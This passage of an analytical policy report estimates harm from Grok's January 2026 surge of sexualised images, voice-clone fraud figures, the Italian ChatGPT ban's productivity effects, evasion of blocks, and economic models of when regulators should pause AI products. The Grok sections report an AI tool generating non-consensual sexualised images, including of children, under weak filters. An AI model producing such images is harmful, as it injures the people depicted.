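CCDH's total averages about 273,000 sexualised images a day over 11 days, including about 2,100 of children. That average overstates the first two days, because the surge began on 31 December. CCDH's figure for all images is 4.6 million, and Conger and colleagues' figure from 31 December is 4.4 million, which leaves about 0.2 million for 29 and 30 December together. If 65% of the 4.4 million were sexualised, the same share as in CCDH's data, the rate from 31 December was about 318,000 a day.

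The next table gives the running total at the start of each day. Its last column uses the narrower count by Conger and colleagues, at 200,000 a day from 31 December.

| Start of | Step taken that day | CCDH, flat rate | CCDH, with the slow start | Women only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Paris prosecutors confirm that they will investigate; India's IT ministry sends X a formal notice | 1.1 million | 0.8 million | 0.4 million |
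| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X | 1.9 million | 1.7 million | 1.0 million |
| 8 January | The Commission orders X to keep documents; X restricts @Grok | 2.7 million | 2.7 million | 1.6 million |
| 9 January | (end of the counts) | 3.0 million | 3.0 million | 1.8 million |

Indonesia's block, Ofcom's formal investigation and the Commission's proceedings all came after the counts ended, when about three million images already existed. Ofcom's first contact was very fast by the standards of the comparison table, but more than half of the images were public by then.

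A separate count suggests that the daily rate is of the right order of magnitude. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh examined everything the @Grok account posted in one 24-hour period that week and identified about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. That is about 160,000 a day, roughly half the adjusted CCDH rate and somewhat below the rate for women alone. The count covers a single day, so it isn't enough to show which definition is better.

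### Why fraud with cloned voices has no comparable count

For voice cloning, the available figures are annual totals of reported fraud. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center included a section on AI in its report for 2025, for the first time in its 25 years. It recorded 22,364 AI-related complaints and losses of nearly $893 million, about 4% of all losses reported to it that year. These cases involved fake social media profiles, identification documents and videos as well as voice clones, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

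Investment scams, which don't need a cloned voice, accounted for $632 million of the $893 million total, iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported. That leaves about $260 million for everything else, including calls in the voice of a relative. The FBI said that the total may be too low, and many victims of a good voice clone presumably never learn that the voice was fake. But the total may also include some cases that involved no AI, because it covers complaints that "contained references to" AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. Someone who bought shares in an imaginary AI company could well file such a complaint.

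The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a longer data series, but its categories are broader. Reported losses to imposter scams, in which someone pretends to be a relative, a company or an official, rose from $2.95 billion in 2024 to $3.5 billion in 2025, according to FTC (2026). The FTC does not separate scams that use cloned voices from other imposter scams. Reports of people posing as government officials rose by 40%, and the FTC attributes part of that rise to text messages about unpaid road tolls.

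Over the same year, losses to fraud of all kinds rose from $12.5 billion to $15.9 billion, or 27%, while imposter losses rose by about 19%. If cloned voices were driving the growth in American fraud, imposter losses should have grown faster than other fraud losses, but they grew more slowly. This is weak evidence against a large effect, since a real rise in voice-cloning calls could easily go unnoticed in such a broad category.

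The two agencies' figures can't be added together because the FTC's database takes in reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, so the same loss can appear in both. An FTC official also acknowledged that reported losses are only a fraction of real losses, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

Even a perfect total would not show how much harm regulators' delay caused. Complaints rarely identify the software, which could be ElevenLabs' tool, a competitor's or a model that the fraudster downloaded. The FBI's AI series starts in 2025, the year after the FCC's ruling on cloned voices, so it has no earlier figure for comparison. The ruling did not restrict the tools, so there is no date when the supply of cloned voices should have fallen. Grok's images could be counted because one account posted them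 publicly. Harm done in private phone calls leaves no such record, so the lack of a number for voice cloning does not mean it did less damage.

### Harms that end with the fault and harms that remain

Some harms last only as long as the fault in the service. People who used ChatGPT in early 2023 had no proper notice of how OpenAI used their data, and children could sign up without any age check. Once OpenAI fixed these faults, new users no longer faced them. The harm caused by delay in such cases depends on exposure, which is the number of users multiplied by the days they use the service, so a late order still prevents further exposure.

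Other harms continue after the company has fixed the product. CCDH checked its sample on 15 January, a week after X's first restriction, and 29% of the sexualised images of children were still accessible on X. Scaled up, that would be about 6,800 images, although a share based on 101 images is imprecise. Engadget reported that after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open it. Neither a restriction on the tool nor an order to preserve documents removes these images, and the work of removing them grows with each day of delay.

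Grok also continued to cause harm after the January restrictions. Wired still found sexual deepfakes on its website in June, and in July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok so that it could not make sexualised images of her, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*. The 11-day totals therefore cover only the most visible period of the harm.

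Data that a company has already used in training is harder to classify. A company can stop training on users' conversations within a day and delete the stored text soon after, but nobody can find and remove the changes that one person's messages made to the model's parameters. The only certain way to undo them is to retrain the model without those messages. OpenAI gave Italians a way to object to training about five months after launch, and DeepSeek gave Korean users one after 61 days. The Korean regulator recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had passed to another firm, but neither it nor the Italian regulator asked for a model to be retrained. For anyone whose messages had already gone into training, the effect of the delay was therefore permanent. How much harm it did is unknown, because a model usually reproduces very little of any one conversation.

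Money lost to fraud is also rarely recovered, so a later rule can protect people from future fraud but doesn't help those already defrauded.

### What earlier action could have prevented

X restricted the @Grok account on 8 January, eight days after the surge, and the counts end that day. A regulator could have reduced the counts only by getting X to impose the restriction sooner. If X had acted on 5 January, when Ofcom first wrote to it, the roughly 1.3 million images from the following four days, 42% of the total, might not have existed. Acting on 3 January could have prevented about 1.9 million, or 64%. By then, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026), a post from the Grok account had already acknowledged "lapses in safeguards".

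These are upper limits because they assume the restriction would have stopped the images completely. Conger and colleagues wrote that it reduced them significantly, but paying users could still edit pictures for several days. X later said its measures had cut violations by about half. If the 8 January restriction had been only that effective, acting on 5 January would have prevented closer to 600,000 images.

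No regulator in the comparison table has imposed a binding measure on a product that fast. The two quickest orders, Italy's against DeepSeek and Indonesia's block on Grok, each came ten days after the surge it responded to. For Grok, that was 10 January, so even an order that quick would have prevented none of the counted images. It could only have affected images made on later days, for which nobody has published a count.

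A regulator's first contact may have had more effect than the table suggests. X introduced its first restriction one day before Ofcom's deadline for an explanation. X was under other pressures too, so the timing is only weak evidence that Ofcom's contact prompted the restriction.

X was better placed than any regulator to prevent the surge. It started its crisis protocol on 28 December, three days before Musk's post, and a restriction that day would have preceded every image in CCDH's count. The filters were also weak before the button was introduced. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Most of the three million images could therefore have been prevented only before 31 December, by people able to test the filters before millions of users did. No regulator had asked X about the filters by then.

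## What blocking an AI service costs and whether blocks hold

Blocking a product within days could prevent some of the harm that builds up during a surge, but it also takes the product away from everyone who uses it harmlessly. The best evidence on the effects of losing access comes from Italy, where OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable from 31 March to 28 April 2023. Economists' studies of those four weeks have conflicting results. One paper found that less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT, while another found that beginners suffered most.

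### Why the Italian ban makes a good test

It is hard to measure ChatGPT's effects by comparing users with non-users, because early users may also be more skilled, more motivated or busier. The Italian ban avoided this problem by removing ChatGPT from a whole country on one day, while people in neighbouring countries kept their access. That makes it a *natural experiment*, an event outside the researchers' control that lets them compare affected and unaffected groups. The Garante acted to protect privacy, not because of how anyone was working, and gave no warning, so firms and developers could not prepare.

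Most of the studies use a method called *difference-in-differences*. Researchers measure how much something changed in Italy after the ban began, then subtract the change over the same period in comparison countries:

effect = (Italy during the ban − Italy before) − (comparison during the ban − comparison before)

Suppose Italian developers' output fell from 100 to 90 in April, while French output fell from 100 to 96 because of the Easter holiday. Subtracting the French drop from the Italian one gives an estimated effect of the ban of −6. The method assumes that without the ban, Italian output would have moved in parallel with French output. Researchers can't check that directly, but they can check whether the two moved together in the weeks before the ban.

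*Synthetic control* suits cases where no single country is a good match. Researchers combine data from many other countries, weighting them to match Italy as closely as possible before the ban. The estimated effect is the difference between Italy and this weighted combination after the ban.

### Programmers' output

The first estimate came out on 20 April, while the ban was still in force. For *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used data from GitHub, a website that logs every public action by the programmers who store and share code there. They followed 8,193 users, 1,786 of them in Italy and the rest in Austria and France, and compared the last Monday and Tuesday before the ban with the first Monday and Tuesday after it began. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing a software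 release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. The paper's headline finding that output fell by about 50% comes from this result. Over the next three working days there was no significant difference.

The 50% fall is very uncertain, and it covers only releases, which are finished versions that other people can download. Most programming work on a given day does not produce one. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and users who listed no organisation had none on any measure. About 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation, so the fall amounts to roughly 23 fewer user-days with a release. The margin of error on the fall runs from about 10% to 90%. Only one of the eight tests for those two days gave a clear result, so some of the effect could be luck.

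Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison countries, and used four working days on each side of the block. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, but developers became about a third less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug or request) on a given day.

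Users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, about half the sample, became more productive, while more experienced users were largely unaffected. The newer users' chance of doing any productive work on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from an average of 23%, and a measure of how many of their proposed changes project owners accepted rose by nearly half from a low base. The increase in accepted changes survived a correction for the number of tests run, but the increase in the chance of productive work became much less certain.

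ChatGPT's mistakes could explain why some people did better without it. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test by Samia Kabir and colleagues in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. A beginner might lose more time to such an error than the tool saved. Kreitmeir and Raschky acknowledge that ChatGPT may instead have distracted people. Their data don't show who was using it.

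Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Code*. They collected 16 weeks of public activity by 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal, covering eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks after it. They measured productivity by adding up new projects, changes to code and proposals to merge changes into a project. Productivity in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban, then returned to its earlier level. In the first week alone, it fell by 8.7%. Among the newest quarter of users, productivity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered a month after ChatGPT returned. The other groups showed no significant fall.

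A 6.4% loss over four weeks is about a day and a quarter of work per Italian developer on GitHub, counting those who never used ChatGPT. The study also found that developers started using new programming languages 8.4% less often during the ban, though that estimate is only weakly significant.

Its finding on collaboration is harder to interpret. Developers reviewed and discussed one another's code 9.6% more after the ban than before it, though they hadn't done so significantly less during it. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the increase to time ChatGPT freed up. But Italians also had ChatGPT before the ban, so its return alone shouldn't have raised activity above the earlier level. Developers may have been catching up on postponed work.

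### Share prices and financial analysts

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, studied investors' reactions by matching 228 listed Italian firms with 228 firms of similar size and profits in the same industries elsewhere in the EU and in Britain. They counted firms as exposed to ChatGPT if they worked in information or in professional, scientific and technical services, where the tool can help with many tasks. Exposed Italian firms underperformed by 8.7% during the ban, with estimates from 6.8% to 9.2% depending on the measure of exposure. Smaller and younger firms also lagged, by about 7%.

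The loss for exposed Italian firms was smaller than 8.7% suggests. In the comparison group, exposed firms outperformed other firms by 4.7%, so in Italy they fell behind other firms by about 4%. More than half of the measured effect is therefore a gain that exposed Italian firms missed.

Four weeks of lost work would not explain even a 4% fall. If a firm is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing a month's profit would reduce its value by only about half a percent. Investors may instead have feared years of stricter regulation in Italy. The exposed firms' shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT came back, which fits that explanation. Unrelated news about a few large companies could also have affected the estimates, which give more weight to bigger firms.

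The paper tested some other explanations. Exposed firms did not react the same way when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy's debt in August 2022, so they were probably not just more sensitive to bad news about the country. The results were similar with only British firms as the comparison group, a check made in case investors expected bans elsewhere in the EU. But the ban had no significant effect on the Italian stock market as a whole.

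The evidence on financial analysts is more convincing. Bertomeu and colleagues studied 177 analysts, about a third of them based in Italy, who covered 112 Italian firms. They compared analysts inside and outside the country who followed the same firm, so anything that happened to the firm would affect both groups. During the ban, the analysts in Italy were 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast for a given firm.

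*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of this research, adds a check on whether analysts had stopped using the tool. Tests for AI-generated text suggested that Italian analysts used AI less during the ban. Their forecasts also became less accurate, and the effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked most like AI-assisted writing. Software that detects AI text makes mistakes, but none of the GitHub studies has comparable evidence about who used ChatGPT.

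### Why the results conflict

| Study | People or firms studied | Comparison | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 8,193 GitHub users | Austria and France | 2 working days before and after the ban began | Releases down about 50% among users who listed an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 GitHub users | Austria, France and Spain | 4 working days before and after the ban began | No overall effect on output; gains for the less experienced |
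| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 GitHub users | France and Portugal | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after | Output down 6.4%; down 15.2% for the newest users |
| Bertomeu and colleagues, 2023 | 228 Italian firms | 228 similar European firms | The ban period | Exposed firms about 9% behind |
| Bertomeu and colleagues, 2023 | 177 analysts | Analysts abroad covering the same firms | January to April 2023 | Forecasts 10.9% less likely |

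The 2024 paper mainly measures whether a developer did any productive work on a given day, whereas Bonabi and colleagues measure how much. A developer who made three code changes instead of five would appear unaffected on the first measure. This can't fully explain why the studies' results differ, though, because Kreitmeir and Raschky got broadly similar results when they used counts.

The difference between the two studies' results more likely comes from the baseline periods they used before the ban than from how much of the ban they covered. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short to capture the effect on software projects, which take weeks. But they found a larger fall in the first week, which includes the four days that the 2024 paper studied, than over the whole ban. One unusual week in Italy could distort a four-day baseline. An eight-week baseline includes early February,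 when Italian output was about 6% higher, relative to the other countries, than it was just before the ban. That difference was not statistically significant, but it raises the baseline average. Against only the last four weeks before the ban, the weekly figures from Bonabi and colleagues imply a fall of about 4% rather than 6.4%.

The two papers also define "less experienced" differently. In the 2024 paper, somebody with six years on GitHub could still be in the less experienced half, while the novices in *Beyond Code* are the newest quarter. Complete beginners may have depended on ChatGPT while people with a few years' practice wasted time on its errors, but no study has tested this.

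Some Italians kept using ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through another country. The studies count these people as having lost access, so they probably underestimate the effect of losing it. Bonabi and colleagues looked only at the first week to avoid this problem, assuming that few people had a VPN by then. But Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian searches for VPNs rose most on the first working day of the ban, so this check is weak.

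Italians probably could not use Claude or Google's Bard during the block. The 2024 paper states that both were still accessible, but according to Bonabi and colleagues, Bard reached Europe in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. Bertomeu's team gives the same date for Bard. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code, did stay available. Output fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported, compared with 8.5% in projects written in other languages. A smaller drop is what one would expect if some people had switched to Copilot, but the difference is within the margin of error, and the researchers conclude that few did.

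Together, the GitHub results suggest that the ban caused a small loss of output, perhaps a few percent, most of which ended when access returned. They don't show whether beginners lost or gained.

### What a block would cost today

In March 2023, ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy, about 3% of the population. Most Americans now use generative AI, so blocking a popular chatbot in the United States would interrupt far more people, many of them at work.

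The 2023 results can be used to estimate how much the loss of output from a block might grow. Bonabi and colleagues cite field experiments by Zheyuan Cui and colleagues in which developers with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks. Losing that gain would reduce a person's output by about a fifth. An average fall of 6.4% would be consistent with about three in ten Italian developers depending on ChatGPT at the time. If nearly all of them did, and had nothing to replace it, the average loss could approach 20%. This estimate is crude, because Copilot and ChatGPT were different tools and both have improved greatly since then.

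People now have many more substitutes for a blocked chatbot than they did in 2023. Someone who lost ChatGPT today could open Claude or Gemini within minutes, or run a downloaded model, so a block on one chatbot might disrupt ordinary users less than it did then. It would be much more disruptive for a company that had built its software around the blocked model, since testing a replacement might take weeks. Blocking all the major chatbots at once would be far more disruptive than anything Italy tried.

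The studies also can't show what a long ban would do. Within a week of the order, news outlets reported that OpenAI was offering Italian regulators remedies, and many people expected the service to return. A company that expects to wait a month may postpone some work, but one facing an indefinite ban has to change suppliers or retrain staff. The effect on students, translators or shopkeepers could also have been quite different from the effect on programmers and analysts, whose output is easy to measure.

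### How people got around the Italian ban

OpenAI enforced the ban by refusing connections from Italian internet addresses, so anyone who appeared to be elsewhere could still use ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky used synthetic control to estimate how much the ban increased searches for VPNs, which can make users appear to be in another country. On Monday 3 April, Google's index of VPN searches was 52 points higher in Italy than it would have been without the ban, and over the working week it averaged 21 points higher. The index is a relative scale, not a percentage of all searches. The rise faded over the next three days, presumably because people who wanted a VPN had found one.

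The paper also covers Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The number of Italians connecting through its unlisted entry points, known as bridges, rose by about 9% that week, while the number using ordinary entry points hardly changed. Bridges are harder for websites to recognise and refuse, so this is what one would expect if people were trying to reach a blocked service.

These figures show that many people tried to get around the ban, but they don't measure how many of the 1.8 million users succeeded. Some who searched for a VPN may not have installed one. Employees had less opportunity, because many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks. Bertomeu and colleagues add that a VPN can slow the connection and listed companies often have strict network security. An Italian bank would therefore have been more likely to comply than a freelance programmer working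 at home.

A block that some people evade can still achieve what a regulator wants. The Garante's order got OpenAI to change ChatGPT within weeks, although Italians could have used a VPN to get around it. The order did less to protect the people who evaded it, because they were still sending OpenAI the same personal data under the terms that had worried the regulator.

### DeepSeek's spread after regulators acted

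DeepSeek's removal from Italian app stores left a much larger gap, because its website still worked for people who had already registered. Regulators elsewhere in Europe struggled even to get the app removed. In June 2025, after DeepSeek ignored a request to withdraw its apps in Germany, Berlin's data protection authority reported them to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. Such a report is not an order, and both companies kept the app in their German stores, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later*.

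The same study reports estimates of DeepSeek's market share published in January 2026 by Microsoft's AI Economy Institute. The share was low in North America and Europe but reached 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It was about 25% in Iran, 23% in Syria, 18% in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe. Microsoft is not a neutral source, since it sells competing AI products and bars its employees from using DeepSeek, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate DeepSeek's success.

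*DeepSeek One Year Later* concludes that regulation and security warnings held DeepSeek back in the West but did not slow it elsewhere. It bases the second claim partly on a figure from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, rose 960% in the nine months after R1 came out.

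The 960% figure is weak evidence about whether blocks hold. A download from Hugging Face is a copy of the model, which a developer can run on their own computers without sending data to DeepSeek. The Italian order concerned the company's processing of Italians' data, so an Italian firm running its own copy was not evading it. The figure also covers the whole world and is measured from a time when few people had heard of DeepSeek. It does show how widely the model has spread beyond the reach of any order to the company, which released R1 under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify it.

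There are also strong explanations other than regulation for DeepSeek's low share in the West. In Europe only Italy imposed a full ban, and American bans mainly covered government devices, so ordinary people could still use the app. If regulation were the main cause, DeepSeek should have done much worse in Italy than in France or Germany, and better in the United States than in Europe. Comparing those countries before and after January 2025, like the comparisons economists made for ChatGPT, would be a much better test than comparing the West with the rest of the world.

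The timing also suggests that novelty mattered. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US store in January 2025, so Americans were willing to try it. Its worldwide website traffic peaked two days before the Italian order. Many Western users already had ChatGPT and probably went back to it once they had satisfied their curiosity.

In many of the countries where DeepSeek did well, the alternatives were expensive or unavailable. Its chatbot is free, and Bright Simons of the Ghanaian think tank Imani said that Africans "can't afford very expensive solutions apart from open source". American companies don't offer their services in Russia, Iran or several other countries under sanctions, and ChatGPT is not accessible in China. Microsoft also found that some Chinese phones, including Huawei's, come with DeepSeek installed or built in, so their users don't need an app store to get it.

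Regulation probably had some effect in the West. Government bans and public warnings gave employers a reason to forbid DeepSeek, and Italians could no longer get the app from their usual store. But price, habit and the lack of competition can account for most of the pattern on their own. DeepSeek's high shares in Russia, Iran and China suggest that restrictions on access can be powerful when they last for years and cover most of the leading products. Those countries lacked the American services, and DeepSeek took much of the market.

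*DeepSeek One Year Later* points out that action against a Chinese company may leave Europeans more dependent on American ones. That dependence would last longer than the few days of lost work that the ChatGPT studies measured, and none of those studies could detect it.

### The Grok blocks

There appear to be no public figures on how many people in Indonesia and Malaysia used Grok during the short blocks of January 2026 or returned to it afterwards. Italy's experience with ChatGPT suggests that some users turned to VPNs, but it can't show how many, because Italians wanted ChatGPT largely for work and people might react differently to a ban on an image tool.

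Evasion also matters more for a tool like Grok. If a block stops most people from using ChatGPT, most people's data is safer, even if a determined minority gets around it. With fake nude images, that minority may include the people who do the harm, and one of them can make hundreds of pictures. A national block doesn't stop users in other countries either, so someone in London could still have used Grok to make a fake nude from a photograph of a woman in Jakarta. Only a change to the tool itself, such as the one X announced on 14 January, could prevent that.

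## Economic models of when to act

A regulator that has to decide quickly about a new AI product may allow one that proves harmful or pause one that proves harmless. Economists have built models that weigh these two mistakes against each other, and the models differ on whether uncertainty is a reason to slow a technology down or to spread it faster.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a product is harmful with probability p. If it is harmful, each day of use by one person does net harm h, and if it is harmless, each such day brings benefit b. Allowing it costs p × h per user-day on average, and pausing it costs (1 − p) × b. Pausing is therefore better when

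p × h > (1 − p) × b, or equivalently p > b ÷ (b + h).

If the harm would be nine times the benefit, a regulator should pause the product once the probability of harm exceeds 10%. A pause can therefore make sense even when the product is probably safe. If the harm and benefit would be equal, the threshold is 50%.

American judges face the same choice when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the trial is over. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, Posner (1986) wrote the rule as a formula with the same structure. The formula counts only irreparable harm, meaning harm that the final judgment could not repair, and judges can add harm to third parties on either side. For an AI product, harm to the people in the photographs would count on one side and harm to users who lose access on the other. A fake nude that keeps circulating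 would count for much more than a missing privacy notice.

The stapler distributor had also posted a $5 million bond, from which its supplier could claim losses if the injunction turned out to be wrong. Users who lose access to a chatbot because of a mistaken order normally have no such fund.

### Growth and exposure

The number of users multiplies both sides of the inequality, so in this simple form it cancels out. Growth does affect how much each day of delay matters. If a product starts with N users and doubles every d days, its exposure over T days is

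N × (d ÷ ln 2) × (2^(T ÷ d) − 1) user-days.

The table applies this to a product with 1 million users on the first day.

| Doubling time | Exposure if the regulator acts on day 4 | Exposure if it acts on day 10 | Reduction from acting earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days (close to DeepSeek in late January 2025) | 8.7 million | 89 million | 90% |
| 10 days (close to ChatGPT in its first weeks) | 4.6 million | 14.4 million | 68% |
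| No growth | 4 million | 10 million | 60% |

With a two-day doubling time, more than half of the ten-day exposure falls in the last two days.

The formula soon stops being accurate, because a product that kept doubling every two days would go from a million users to the world's population in 26 days. Growth slows long before that. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites survey figures in which the share of American adults using generative AI rose only from 45% to 56% in the 15 months to November 2025. The formula also fails for a feature that a company switches on for everyone at once. If 100 million people used such a feature from the first day, acting on day 4 instead of day 10 would cut exposure by 60%, the same percentage as for any product with a constant number of users, but that 60% would be 600 million user-days.

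Growth can also increase the loss from a mistaken pause. Suppose the first product in the table would level off at 100 million users, and a regulator pauses it for ten days while investigating whether it is harmful. If it is, the pause prevents 89 million user-days of harm. If it is harmless and growth resumes where it stopped, all later growth comes ten days late, and users eventually lose ten days of use at the full 100 million, or a billion user-days. If the harm per user-day is nine times the benefit, the probability of harm at which a pause breaks even rises from 10% to about 55%. The loss is smaller if people who heard about the product during the pause all sign up when it ends, and a famous product probably recovers much of its lost growth that way. Still, the 10% rule is too favourable to pausing a product that is only starting to grow.

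### Slower adoption when harm may be permanent

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out badly. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There is some probability of a "disaster," in which the new technology proves to have many harmful uses. Sectors that have switched then suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some can't switch back.

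Society can learn how likely a disaster is only by waiting, and each year without one makes it seem less likely. It is therefore best to adopt the technology first in the sectors where damage would be smallest and add the others as confidence grows, so adoption starts slowly and later speeds up. In the paper's numerical example, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors that have adopted can't go back. Full adoption takes about 40 years.

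If the new technology improves faster, at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay would preserve most of them. This result holds only if the damage would exceed what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

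The case for delaying adoption depends on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back at once, it would make sense to adopt the new technology whenever it is currently better than the old one, and there would be no reason to wait. The precautionary argument is therefore weak for a chatbot that its company can withdraw within a day, but much stronger for a downloadable model or a harm that outlasts the product.

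The time scale also limits the model's usefulness to a regulator during a surge. Under its learning rule, a week without a disaster lowers the estimated probability from 20% by less than 0.02 percentage points. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that misuse can become known without widespread adoption, and acknowledge that early use might also teach society about the risks.

### Faster adoption when use reveals harm

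*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), by the University of Toronto economist Gans, models a planner who chooses what share of potential users get a technology in each of two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of potential users who get it in that period, so releasing it to everyone reveals whether it is harmful, while releasing it to nobody reveals nothing.

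When adoption is reversible, even a pessimistic planner has a reason to release the product. The first period may do harm, but the planner learns from it whether to withdraw the product or keep it. The paper also considers "lab learning", in which researchers can discover the harm without any release, as in the model by Acemoglu and Lensman.

The next table shows how much these assumptions change the 10% threshold. It gives the highest probability of harm at which immediate release to everyone is the best choice, calculated from Gans's payoffs, assuming that harm is nine times the benefit and that both periods matter equally.

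| How the regulator learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | 18% | 5% |
| In the lab, with a 50% chance of finding any harm | 10% | 7% |

The 18% threshold comes from the expected payoff of a full release. The manuscript's formula for it has a minus sign where the payoff requires a plus, so it would give a higher figure.

In the irreversible case, learning from use favours a partial release when the probability is close to 10%. At 10%, the planner would start with half the potential users. At 11%, the planner would start with about 45%, although the simple rule would forbid any release. Gans therefore finds that learning from use makes optimistic planners more cautious and pessimistic ones bolder.

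The result for the reversible case can become extreme. If the first period is one week and the second is the remaining 51 weeks of the year, releasing the product to everyone is optimal in the model unless the probability of harm exceeds 85%. No sensible regulator would do that, because the model assumes that a single week reveals all harm and that stopping the product ends it. Grok's images revealed the problem, but some stayed online after X had restricted the tool.

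The other important assumption is that learning rises in strict proportion to use. But many harms would show up in a small trial. If one user in a thousand suffers a harm, a trial with 3,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one case, and the regulator would learn little from adding millions more. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary from Economic Policy, the journal that published Gans's paper, gives examples of harms for which a small trial would be less useful: misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. These depend on how a whole society responds. Grok falls between these two kinds of harm, because testers could have found the weak filters but might not have foreseen how users would copy one another.

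### Testing, liability and optimistic developers

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) considers whether developers would make the right choice without being forced to. It finds that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval is enough to bring about the best outcome. When testing is cheap, combining mandatory testing with liability, under which developers pay for the harm they cause to others, comes close to that outcome.

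Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) changed their conclusion in a revised version of the paper with the same title, which recommends a two-stage procedure. The regulator first decides whether a product is safe enough for immediate release or must start with a limited number of users. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to approve the product for everyone or have it withdrawn. Liability alone achieves the best outcome only if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk.

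Suppose a developer expects to earn €50 million from a product, and society expects it to do €100 million of damage. If the developer agrees with that estimate and has to pay for the damage, it won't release the product. If it expects only €20 million of damage, it will release the product and pay only after the harm is done. A tax in advance could correct for the difference, but the regulator would need to know how much damage each developer really expects, and developers would overstate it to pay less tax. A limit on the number of users works without that knowledge because it applies to every developer regardless of what it expects.

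Liability is weaker still when a company can't pay for all the damage. In one variant of the model, a developer owes at most its sales revenue for the period. Under that cap, OpenAI would have owed nothing for ChatGPT's first two months, when the service was free.

The argument for testing relies on small trials being informative. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the first few users add far more information than later ones, whereas in Gans's model every user adds the same amount. This difference explains much of why Guerreiro and colleagues favour a limited trial, while in Gans's reversible case it is better to release the product to everyone or to nobody. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that the regulator sees the trial's results and that developers are never more worried than society. Their model measures welfare using society's estimate of the risk, so it can't show how much welfare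 would be lost by requiring approval if the developer were right and the regulator too fearful.

For irreversible releases, the model again gives the break-even rule, under which regulators allow a product only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. It gives this result because it treats irreversibility as if the second period did not matter, so waiting or running a small trial has no value. Acemoglu and Lensman include the future in their model and find that waiting is most valuable when a release is irreversible.

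### What a regulator knows in the first week

All these models require a probability of harm and values for the harm and the benefit. In the first week of a surge, a regulator can do little more than guess at these. If the harm could be anywhere from equal to the benefit to 99 times as large, the break-even probability ranges from 50% down to 1%, so a regulator who thinks the product is perhaps 10% likely to be harmful still can't tell whether to act.

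Even the benefit of widely used products is hard to measure. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a sum of money. The average amount users wanted was $124.50, or about $4 a day, but the median was $11.40, or 38 cents a day. In a smaller survey in December 2024, the median was 52 cents for the month. The average is the right figure for adding up a country's losses, but it depends heavily on a minority who value the tools very highly. About 12% refused even $500, the highest offer. The answers were also hypothetical, and they concerned losing every chatbot at once rather than one of several substitutes.

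Harm is even harder to express in these units. Estimating Grok's harm per user-day would require the number of people who were editing photographs, which X has not published, and a monetary value for each image of a person who had not consented.

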